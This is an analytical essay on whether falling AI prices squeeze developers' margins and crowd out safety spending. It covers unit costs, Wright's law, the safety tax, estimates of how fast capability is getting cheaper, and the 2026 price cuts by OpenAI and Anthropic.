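# How Falling AI Costs Affect Developers' Incentives to Invest in Safety

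## Unit costs, margins and the kinds of safety spending

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models and sell access to them. By most estimates, the price of a given level of capability has fallen several-fold a year. These companies' safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time they put into finding and reducing the harm their models could do. They test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse some requests, filter what users send, and fund research into better ways to do these things.

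There are two opposing views of how falling AI prices affect spending on safety. One is that cheap AI leaves developers with less money and less time, so safety suffers. The other is that cheap AI also makes safety work cheaper and developers richer, so they can afford more of it. Both views depend on a few ideas from accounting and industrial economics, and on one from AI safety research.

### Cost, price and margin

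A developer's unit cost is what it pays for chips, electricity and data-center space to supply one unit of output, such as a completed task or a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The margin per unit is the price minus the unit cost, and gross margin is the same difference as a share of revenue. Neither figure includes the cost of creating the model. Developers have to fund training, research and most safety work from these margins or with money from investors.

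Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 to supply them. Then a better chip halves the unit cost. What the developer gains depends on what happens to the price:

| | Price | Unit cost | Margin per unit | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | $10.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 | 60% |
| Price stays put | $10.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 80% |
| Price falls by the amount saved | $8.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 75% |
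| Price halves as well | $5.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | 60% |
| Price war | $2.50 | $2.00 | $0.50 | 20% |

Pass-through is the share of a cost reduction that reaches customers as a lower price. If the cost of a unit falls from $4 to $2 and the price falls from $10 to $8, pass-through is 100 percent and the developer still earns $6 per unit. The margin per unit shrinks only if the price falls by more than the cost. If the price instead halves to $5, gross margin stays at 60 percent, but the developer earns $3 per unit, half as much as before. Its total gross profit is then unchanged if customers respond by buying twice as many tokens, and higher if they buy three times as many.

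Prices can also stay below cost for a while. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) likened current AI prices to the years when venture capital paid for part of every Uber ride, and expected the subsidy to end once public shareholders demand profits. A price cut may therefore reflect investors' willingness to fund losses rather than lower costs. List prices also miss part of the decline in quality-adjusted price, meaning the price of a fixed level of capability. They do show direct cuts, such as the 80 percent cut OpenAI made to the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model in the summer of 2026, which Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported. But when a developer replaces a $10 model with a better $10 model, the list price stays the same while the quality-adjusted price falls.

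### The experience curve

In many industries, unit cost falls as producers make more. The classic evidence is a 1936 study of airplane costs by T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences* that Wright plotted cost against an airplane's place in the production sequence. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell roughly on a straight line, which means that each doubling of output cut the cost by about the same percentage. This relationship is called the experience curve, or Wright's law. The original data were thin, with one of Wright's series covering fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40.

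Write c₀ for the unit cost today and z₀ for all the units made so far. When cumulative output has reached z, the unit cost is

c = c₀ × (z / z₀)^(−α)

where α sets how steep the curve is. The learning rate, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines as 1 − 2^(−α), is the percentage by which cost falls at each doubling. For a learning rate of 20 percent, α is about 0.32, and every doubling leaves 80 percent of the previous cost. Ten doublings leave 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11 percent of the original cost. That sounds dramatic, but ten doublings also mean 1,024 times the cumulative output. A factory that has made a hundred units needs a hundred more for its next 20 percent. One that has made a hundred thousand needs another hundred thousand.

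The airframe industry's rule of thumb was that labor per airframe fell 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* examined this rule under the name "Eighty Per Cent Curve". Actual rates vary by factory. Mishina studied Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber during the Second World War. Direct labor per airframe fell almost tenfold, from 142,837 hours for those delivered in September 1941 to 15,316 hours by August 1944. A standard curve fitted to the monthly data gives a fall of 27.9 percent per doubling, though Mishina warns that the usual way of fitting it is statistically unreliable. Over the whole production run, the government's price for the airplane fell by only about 40 percent, because materials, not labor, made up most of the total cost.

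The cause of the curve's downward slope is less clear than the slope itself. Wright pointed to workers getting better at the job, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Mishina observes that this list nearly matches Adam Smith's account of the pin factory, which concerned the scale of production rather than accumulated experience. Scale and experience usually rise together, so cost data alone can rarely separate their effects. Thompson (2012) says in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright took care not to call the result a learning curve.

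In a rival pattern, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year no matter how much anyone produces. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, call this Moore's law, after the regularity in computer chips, and show why it is hard to distinguish from Wright's law. If cumulative output doubles every year and the learning rate is 20 percent, cost falls by 20 percent a year, so it tracks time as closely as it tracks output. In their data on 51 products and technologies, output mostly grew at a steady rate, and forecasts based on time and on output performed about equally well. Lower costs can also cause higher output, because a lower price brings in more buyers.

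If an AI developer's costs fall with its own cumulative output, low prices now win sales that reduce its later costs, and a company that holds back a release falls behind on cost as well as revenue. If costs fall over time regardless of its output, a cautious company loses sales but still gets the cheaper chips and better methods, as do its rivals. Experience alone is unlikely to explain much of the fall in AI costs. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 20 percent, a fivefold fall takes a little over seven doublings, so cumulative output would have to grow roughly 150-fold in a year for costs to fall that far.

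### The safety tax and the forms it takes

In a 2019 talk quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls it the safety tax and defines it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. The tax need not be money. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial, also counts developers' time, extra computing and lost performance. It describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to a total tax, where the safe version is useless.

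The tax can even be negative. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, gives the example of InstructGPT in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. OpenAI trained this version of its GPT-3 language model on human feedback to follow instructions. It was easier to use than the raw model, and evaluators preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

The safety tax is the extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one, which is different from what a developer actually spends on safety. Spending can drop because the tax has dropped, which leaves nobody worse off, or because the developer no longer feels able to pay. "Crowding out" refers only to a drop caused by pressure on money or time.

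Falling prices affect safety spending differently depending on whether it is a fixed cost per model, a cost per use, or a delay before release. Leike makes nearly the same division, into development, performance and time-to-deployment taxes.

Fixed costs, such as pre-release evaluations, safety training and research, are the same whether the model serves a thousand customers or a hundred million. Leike roughly guessed that the work on InstructGPT came to between 5 and 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, and that most of it would have been needed for a model a tenth or ten times the size. A developer's ability to recover fixed costs depends on its margin per unit multiplied by the number of units it sells. Recovering the cost of a $60 million safety program takes 10 million sales at a margin of $6, and 20 million at a margin of $3. The lower margin will not matter to a developer whose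 sales grow fast enough, but it might matter to a small one.

Safeguards that run on every request are part of unit cost. Suppose a filter adds 40 cents to the $4 in the example above. If the filter is itself an AI model, the better chip halves its cost too, and the surcharge stays at 10 percent. If human reviewers do the work, the 40 cents stays the same, and the surcharge rises to 20 percent of the new $2 unit cost. In the price war, where the developer earns 50 cents per million tokens, even the 20-cent filter takes two fifths of that. Lost quality also counts as a unit cost, which Leike measures as extra computing. If a safer model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match a less safe one, the tax is 100 percent.

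Delaying a release costs a developer profit, though the loss may not appear in any budget. Its size depends on how long the model would have sold and on what rivals do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Cheaper computing may speed up automated tests, but it does little to shorten the months spent on human testing or on arguing over the results. Experience helps more. Leike estimated that the alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months and the equivalent work on a later model took three, because the team could reuse its data and code. He warned that the saving would not last, since more capable models will at some point need new methods.

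How much each of these hurts a developer depends on what buyers value and what rivals compete on. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. He imagines a race so tight that a project building a system twice as capable at half the price loses because it needs 100 days longer. In a slow-moving market, the same delay would hardly matter, and a few percent on the unit cost might decide which developer wins.

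### The crowding-out claim and its rival

The claim that falling prices crowd out safety is a chain, and it needs every link:

1. The quality-adjusted price of AI falls. Hardly anyone disputes this, although a cut that investors finance can be reversed.
2. The fall shrinks developers' margins, or the stream of cheaper and better models shortens the time for which each one sells. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* drew the first inference from OpenAI's price cuts, predicting that margins would "either shrink dramatically or disappear altogether". The link breaks if unit costs fall as far as prices, and total profit can hold up even on thin margins if volume grows enough.
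3. Developers respond by cutting safety. They might cut something else. They might also find that safety sells: in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, and competition among those businesses generally raises investment in safety.

The third link usually rests on the argument, as *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* summarizes it, that any laboratory that pays a large safety tax loses out to one that does not. Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax on performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. Leike's example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though the products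 differed in other ways and Leike treated the case as only a correlation. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* replies that this argument assumes a tax on every task. A safeguard that multiplies the cost of a task by 100, applied only to the riskiest 0.1 percent of tasks, adds about 10 percent to the total cost, though even that could be too much by Leike's standard.

Low safety spending would not by itself confirm the crowding-out claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, arrives late or is hard to trace, which gives companies weak reasons to prevent it at any price level. The crowding-out claim is that falling prices weaken those reasons further.

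Falling prices could instead lead to more safety work. Much of this work consists of running models to test them, filter their inputs or have one check another, so the same budget buys more of it when computing gets cheaper. Lower costs can also enlarge the market and increase developers' total profit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives another reason to expect some of the gain to reach safety. If each further step in capability is worth less to a developer than the one before, a developer that grows more powerful by any route will give up more capability for safety. The argument assumes that the developer takes the risks seriously and limits its safety efforts only because of outside constraints, such as a close rival. Redwood Research also expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances leak to competitors and shrink the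 developer's lead.

This argument is weaker if developers put the savings into more capable models, which may need more safety work. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing can raise or lower safety in a race, depending on how quickly the need for safety work grows. Much also depends on which research AI itself speeds up, which Cotton-Barratt (2024) examines in *AI safety tax dynamics*. The safety tax that developers need to pay falls if safety research is automated before capability research, and rises if the order is reversed.

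The two claims can both be true, because a filter that runs on every request can become almost free in the same year that a month of extra testing becomes unaffordable.

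## How fast AI capability is getting cheaper

Estimates of how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI is falling run from about 40 percent a year to 900-fold a year. The range is wide because researchers measure different things. Some track the cheapest model that can reach a given test score, while others average over all models on sale. They also differ in whether they measure the price per token or per finished task. For the crowding-out claim, the relevant price is the one that determines a developer's revenue.

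### The cheapest way to reach a score

The 13-fold annual figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) used five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill to track the lowest cost of reaching a given score since 2023. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year.

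Their most striking example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question, a fall of about 725-fold. The example is far from typical, since a 13-fold annual fall would have cut the cost only about 47-fold over the same period.

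The cost of a capability also falls faster when the capability is new. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

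In an earlier Epoch AI study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) found an even wider spread. They tracked the price per token of models that reached set scores on six benchmarks. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the score, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4-level performance on PhD-level science questions. The fastest drops were all recent, and the researchers warned that those drops might not last.

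Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at 5- to 10-fold a year. They combined archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a test, which gave them the price of running the whole test. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

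where logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price with the score held constant. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a test of competition mathematics, with 90 percent confidence intervals of 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the estimate was 4.7-fold. It rests on 13 data points, and the interval is wide enough to include no fall at all.

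Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they find slower price declines than Cottier and colleagues. They count every token a model uses, so a model with cheap tokens doesn't count as cheap if it needs more of them. They leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. But they too find that the price of advanced capability falls fastest. The price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold for those in the lowest band.

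### The average price of what is on sale

The lowest price for a given test score can fall much faster than the average price buyers pay. Suppose five models score 75 percent on a test and each costs $10 per million tokens. A year later, a sixth model with the same score is released at $1, and the other five keep their prices. If buyers then get half their tokens from the new model, the lowest price has fallen by 90 percent and the average price paid by 45 percent.

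| What the researcher measures | First year | Second year | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The price of each existing model | $10.00 | $10.00 | none |
| The average listing (geometric mean) | $10.00 | $6.81 | 32% |
| The average listing, weighted by purchases | $10.00 | $3.16 | 68% |
| The cheapest model with that score | $10.00 | $1.00 | 90% |

All four rows describe the same market. A buyer who shops around sees the price fall tenfold, while a developer that neither cuts its price nor improves its model loses sales.

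*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how the price of the average listing changed in the real market, without weighting by purchases. The data cover 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. Zhu combined thousands of benchmark scores into a single capability scale, then fitted each model's price to its capability and the month. The effect of the month is the change in price at constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used it for computers.

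From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The prices of individual models, tracked from month to month, fell by only 7 percent a year, and the average list price rose slightly. The entire quality-adjusted fall came from new models that offered more capability at about the same price as the models they surpassed.

The 40 percent figure depends on choices that cannot be settled with the data. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale show signs that some models were trained on the questions. Leaving out those six benchmarks barely changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the distances between them, which the index depends on. Depending on how Zhu treats the scores, the central estimate ranges from 29 to 59 percent a year.

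The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall, though the uncertainty interval runs from a 17 percent fall to a rise of about a third. That period ends in the month OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna, so the index may not reflect either that model or its later price cut.

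Averaging over all listings explains only part of the gap between Zhu's and Epoch AI's estimates. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above fixed levels of capability, which is closer to what Emberson and Roodman did. For models above the January 2025 median, the lowest price per token fell 37 percent a year. For those above the top quartile, it fell 57 percent a year, or about 2.3-fold, still far less than 13-fold. Part of the remaining gap may exist because models had passed the median level well before 2025, and prices fall more slowly for older capabilities. Another part probably comes from measuring price per token instead of per task.

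Weighting by purchases instead makes the measured decline faster. For 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, a simpler version of the index fell at a rate of 86 percent a year unweighted, and 95 percent when Zhu weighted each model by the tokens it sold. The sample is small and covers only one marketplace, but the result is consistent with buyers moving quickly to cheap new models. Because a developer's revenue depends on which models customers buy, the unweighted average may understate the pressure on that revenue.

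List prices not adjusted for quality have fallen more slowly, especially for top models. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 60 list prices from 2020 to early 2026 into tiers. Prices halved every 1.1 years among budget models, every 1.55 years in the middle tier, and every 3.6 years among flagships. The flagship estimate is weak evidence of a trend, because it rests on 12 prices and the fitted trend explains only 3 percent of their variation. Du also assigned models to tiers partly by price, which makes the tiers harder to compare. Still, nothing in these data suggests that the list price of the best available model has been falling sharply.

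### Tokens and finished tasks

Many recent systems are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Customers also pay for the tokens in those steps, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight such models on 12 tasks. In 32 percent of the pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80 percent below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38 percent more to use. The same model could also use nearly ten times as many reasoning tokens in one run as in another on the same question.

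Zhu tried to build an index of cost per completed task but could not establish a decline. The estimates range from a fall of 48 percent a year to a rise of 79 percent, measured in logarithms, and every interval includes zero. The estimates are weak because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options, too few to test their result. An earlier version of the paper reported a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew.

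Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues therefore have the better evidence on the price of finished work. But most of it concerns exam questions and puzzles with a definite answer, and the price of long, open-ended jobs may have changed differently.

### The newest models have become dearer to run

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given score fell. Both trends can occur together. For example, if computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much computing, the best score costs ten times more than before.

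On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test. The share was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. The trend in the cost of the best model is based on very few models, with only seven ever holding the record on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two. The data end in November 2025.

The writer Toby Ord has argued that AI progress that relies on extra computing at each use stays expensive, because the developer or customer pays for that computing every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. This holds for any particular task, but each new generation of models brings new tasks that start out expensive.

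This changes the basis for the crowding-out claim. The 13-fold annual fall is in the price of last year's capability, and a developer that earns most of its money from its newest model does not sell at that price yet. But that developer risks facing the same fall once its newest model becomes last year's. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, an OpenAI flagship, with GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model OpenAI released eleven weeks later. Luna put pressure on the flagship because it sold at about a fifth of the price per token and did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks.

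Developers further from the frontier have less protection. Gundlach and colleagues find that open-weight models offer most of the best deals at low and middle prices, while closed models hold most of the top scores. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, is less worried about open models because the leading developers' prices are also falling quickly at every level of performance. That may protect their market share, but not their prices. A high price for the newest model also doesn't guarantee a high margin, since the model costs more to run.

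### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to try to separate falling unit costs from shrinking margins. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep hosting companies' prices close to cost, and the trend in those prices should reflect technology alone. They divide this trend by the fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30 percent a year, to isolate the part due to better algorithms. They estimate the effect of competition by dividing the price trend for closed models by the trend for open ones.

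The table shows the results for two benchmarks. The last row only approximates their estimate of competition because it uses their published trend for open and closed models combined.

| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
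| Remainder, attributed to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

Better chips and algorithms lower the developer's own costs as well as prices, so only the rest of the price fall, the part due to competition, squeezes margins by itself. On these figures, competition accounts for less than a tenth of the fall on GPQA Diamond and more than a third on AIME, measured in logarithms so that the parts add up. However, the confidence intervals for open models and for all models overlap so much that competition's true share could be zero.

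The method also assumes that closed and open models improved at the same technical pace. If closed developers found efficiencies that open ones lacked, the remainder would partly measure those efficiencies rather than competition. If the hosts of open models were cutting their own margins, the row for algorithms would include some of the effect of competition. Still, in the middle band of GPQA Diamond scores, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open ones did not, which hints at real competition.

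The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, because nobody could have sold reasoning profitably at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. But DeepSeek might have had a more efficient design or been willing to lose money. Du's breakdown attributes almost none of the price fall to hardware and the rest to a residual that doesn't separate better software from thinner margins.

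*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least 4-fold a year, while prices fall 5- to 10-fold. These figures suggest that prices have been falling somewhat faster than costs. But the paper takes its figures for algorithms and prices from Gundlach and colleagues, so the comparison is not an independent check.

Some apparent progress in algorithms is a shift of spending from running models to training them. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, a developer can get a model that is cheaper to run by training a small model on the output of a large one, or by training a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense. A tenfold saving in running costs takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much computing in training. The unit cost falls and the gross margin may look healthy, but that margin has to cover a larger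 fixed cost of training as well as most safety work.

Hardware may have done less to make AI cheaper in 2026. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes an unusually severe jump in memory prices, when memory makes up 40 to 50 percent of an AI chip's materials cost. This might help explain why Zhu's index stopped falling that year, though Zhu does not say so. If competition kept developers from passing on the higher cost, their margins would have shrunk even without a fall in prices.

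### Whether this is an experience curve

All of these studies measure how much prices fall per year or per quarter. None relates the price of AI to cumulative output, as an experience curve requires, and nobody appears to have done so with developers' actual costs. A hypothetical curve would be easy to calculate, but it would be hard to learn anything from it.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If cumulative output grew at the same rate, it doubled 2.2 times a year. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall would then imply a learning rate of 69 percent per doubling. Gundlach and colleagues' range would imply 52 to 65 percent. Zhu's 40 percent annual fall would imply about 21 percent, close to the old rule of thumb for airframes.

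The match with airframes means very little, because any two steady trends yield some learning rate. Capacity is also a poor measure of output, because better algorithms get more work out of each chip. If output grew more than 4.6-fold, all of these learning rates are too high.

Evidence from other industries doesn't settle the matter either. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. But *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes that its advantage over a simple time trend was marginal. Lafond and colleagues add that Wright's law, even if true, forecasts better than a time trend only when the growth of output fluctuates a lot. A real test for AI would need individual developers' unit costs from a period when their output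 surged or stalled.

The little evidence available suggests that cost savings don't come mainly from a company's own experience. DeepSeek had served far fewer customers than OpenAI when it undercut OpenAI's price, and open-weight models compete well on cost even though the companies hosting them did not develop them. This evidence is only suggestive, because a lower price doesn't necessarily mean a lower cost. But if savings do mostly spread between companies, a developer that tests for three more months mainly loses three months of sales at the price its newest capability can command, and that price falls fastest at the start.

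## Whether falling prices have squeezed developers' margins

AI prices and developers' costs have fallen together, because better chips and algorithms seem to account for most of the price decline. A price can therefore fall a long way without reducing the developer's margin. Suppose a developer sells 100 million units at $10 each, and each unit costs $6 to supply. If the price then falls to $6 and the unit cost to $3, the gross margin rises from 40% to 50%, although gross profit on the same number of units falls from $400 million to $300 million.

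| | Before | After, same sales | After, double sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $10 | $6 | $6 |
| Unit cost | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Margin per unit | $4 | $3 | $3 |
| Total gross profit | $400 million | $300 million | $600 million |

The price falls by $1.33 for every dollar that the cost falls (a pass-through of 133 percent), so the developer earns less on each unit. Gross margin still rises as a percentage of price, because the price falls by a smaller percentage than the cost. Total gross profit stays the same if unit sales grow by a third.

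Margin per unit can shrink without any competition. Suppose a monopolist's customers buy about 2 percent more whenever the price falls by 1 percent. Its most profitable price is then always twice its unit cost. When the cost falls from $6 to $3, the monopolist cuts its price from $12 to $6, and its margin per unit falls from $6 to $3. But sales quadruple, so total gross profit doubles. An outsider who sees only the 50 percent price cut could mistake this for a squeeze.

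### Selling below cost on purpose

A developer may choose to price below its current cost, so a price below cost doesn't prove that its margins have been squeezed. In *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981), Michael Spence studied firms on an experience curve, where each sale makes later units cheaper. Such a firm should base its price on today's cost minus those later savings. If it values future profit as highly as present profit, it should price as if its cost had already fallen to the level it will eventually reach.

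Suppose a firm's unit cost starts at $6 and will fall to $3, and its best price is a third above its cost. It should then set its price by the final cost and charge $4 from the start, losing $2 on each of the first units and earning $1 on each of the last.

*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), by Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan, models two firms that compete for one buyer after another. The winner of each sale gains experience that lowers its future costs, and the loser misses out on that experience, so both firms have a reason to bid low. A firm that gets ahead can become more likely to win the next sale, and its low prices may eventually drive the other out. It is hard to tell from a low price whether a firm wants to gain experience or to keep its rival from gaining it, because the price does both.

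The timing of low prices can help distinguish pricing for learning from a price war. A firm that prices for learning, as in Spence's model, starts with a low price, and its margin widens as its costs fall. In a price war, a firm cuts its price after launch, soon after a rival's move, and by more than its costs have fallen. Pricing for learning also makes sense only if the firm that made the sales keeps the resulting savings, but the little evidence on AI suggests that these savings mostly spread between companies.

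### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices repeatedly between July and September 2026. From most to least expensive, OpenAI's models include Astra, Sol and Luna, and Anthropic's include Fable, Opus and Sonnet. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives the dates and list prices, shown here in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Date | Change | Old price | New price |
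| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| August 10 | Anthropic cancels a planned increase for Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $2 / $10 |
| August 21 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| September 1 | Anthropic replaces Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |
| September 22 | Anthropic replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
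| September 22 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| September 22 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

The July cut in Luna's price is the hardest to explain by lower costs, because OpenAI had announced the model only five weeks earlier. If the unit cost did not change, the new price covers that cost only if the gross margin at the old price was at least 80 percent. Competition is a simpler explanation. Woolf points out that, on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

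The Sonnet 5 decision also looks like a reaction. Anthropic launched the model in June at a temporary low price, a common way to win customers early, and made that price permanent eleven days after the Luna cut.

The September 22 releases are more ambiguous. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that they came within hours of each other, which left little time for either company to answer the other's prices. Both companies said they were passing savings on to customers, Anthropic from a more efficient model and OpenAI from improvements in how it runs its models. Lower unit costs probably drove part of these cuts, but a company without a close rival could have kept more of the savings. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate spending platform Ramp, told Nolan that the two companies were in a price war that reduced their ability to profit from AI.

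Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75 percent between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but left the other per-token prices unchanged, so the main list prices don't show the cut. Cached input is text the model has already processed earlier in a conversation. Coding agents resend the whole conversation at every step, so they use far more cached text than new text. Woolf estimates that the change made Fable 70 to 75 percent cheaper to use for coding, which assumes that cached text makes up nearly the whole bill.

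### What customers pay

*The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September. The figures come from Ramp's records of what businesses actually paid, so they reflect discounts and switching between models.

That figure reflects both price cuts and customers trading down to cheaper models. Frontier models fell from about 53 percent of usage in early August to 45 percent by September. Trading down affects a developer differently from a price cut. If a customer moves half its tokens from a $2 model to a $1 model, the average price it pays falls by 25 percent. If the developer earns a 60 percent gross margin on both models, that margin doesn't change, but its gross profit from the customer falls by a quarter unless the customer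 uses more.

Many customers did use more. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many AI models, showing that the cost per token fell 57 percent from April to October while total spending rose, so usage must have grown at least 2.3-fold. But Ramp's heaviest users, the top 1 percent of firms by spending, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August.

OpenAI has faced more pressure than Anthropic. From August 1 to early September, the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell 38 percent to 48 cents, while Anthropic's fell 22 percent to 90 cents. Kharazian took the gap as a sign that Anthropic probably had some pricing power, though less than before. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays accounts from managers at three software firms that Anthropic ends a large customer's discount once the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract. This fits Kharazian's view, since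 a company desperate for sales would be unlikely to end discounts at that point.

A developer that charges more than its rivals can lose market share. In May, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the coding work of engineers at the software firm Rippling, and OpenAI's did 16 percent. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reported that the positions had reversed by late October. This is one customer, and price may not have been its only reason to switch.

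### Open-weight models as a price ceiling

Chinese developers are fighting a price war of their own. Roytburg names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the participants and suggests that their cuts also lower prices elsewhere. The cuts can have this effect because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets American companies host the models. Fireworks, for example, offers Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on servers in the United States, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

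A hosted open-weight model limits what the developer of a closed model can charge. An informed customer will pay at most the open model's price plus the value to them of the closed model's extra quality. Suppose hosts sell an open-weight model for $1 per unit, about what it costs them to run. If a closed model is worth $3 more per unit to the customer, its developer can charge up to $4. If the developer's unit cost is also $1, it earns at most $3 per unit.

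If everyone's costs now halve, hosts charge 50 cents, the ceiling on the closed developer's price drops to $3.50, and its own cost drops to 50 cents. In this example, the ceiling forces the developer to pass on the whole saving, but it still earns $3 per unit. A better open-weight model would shrink that margin. If the closed model's advantage fell from $3 to $1, the ceiling would drop to $1.50 and the margin to $1.

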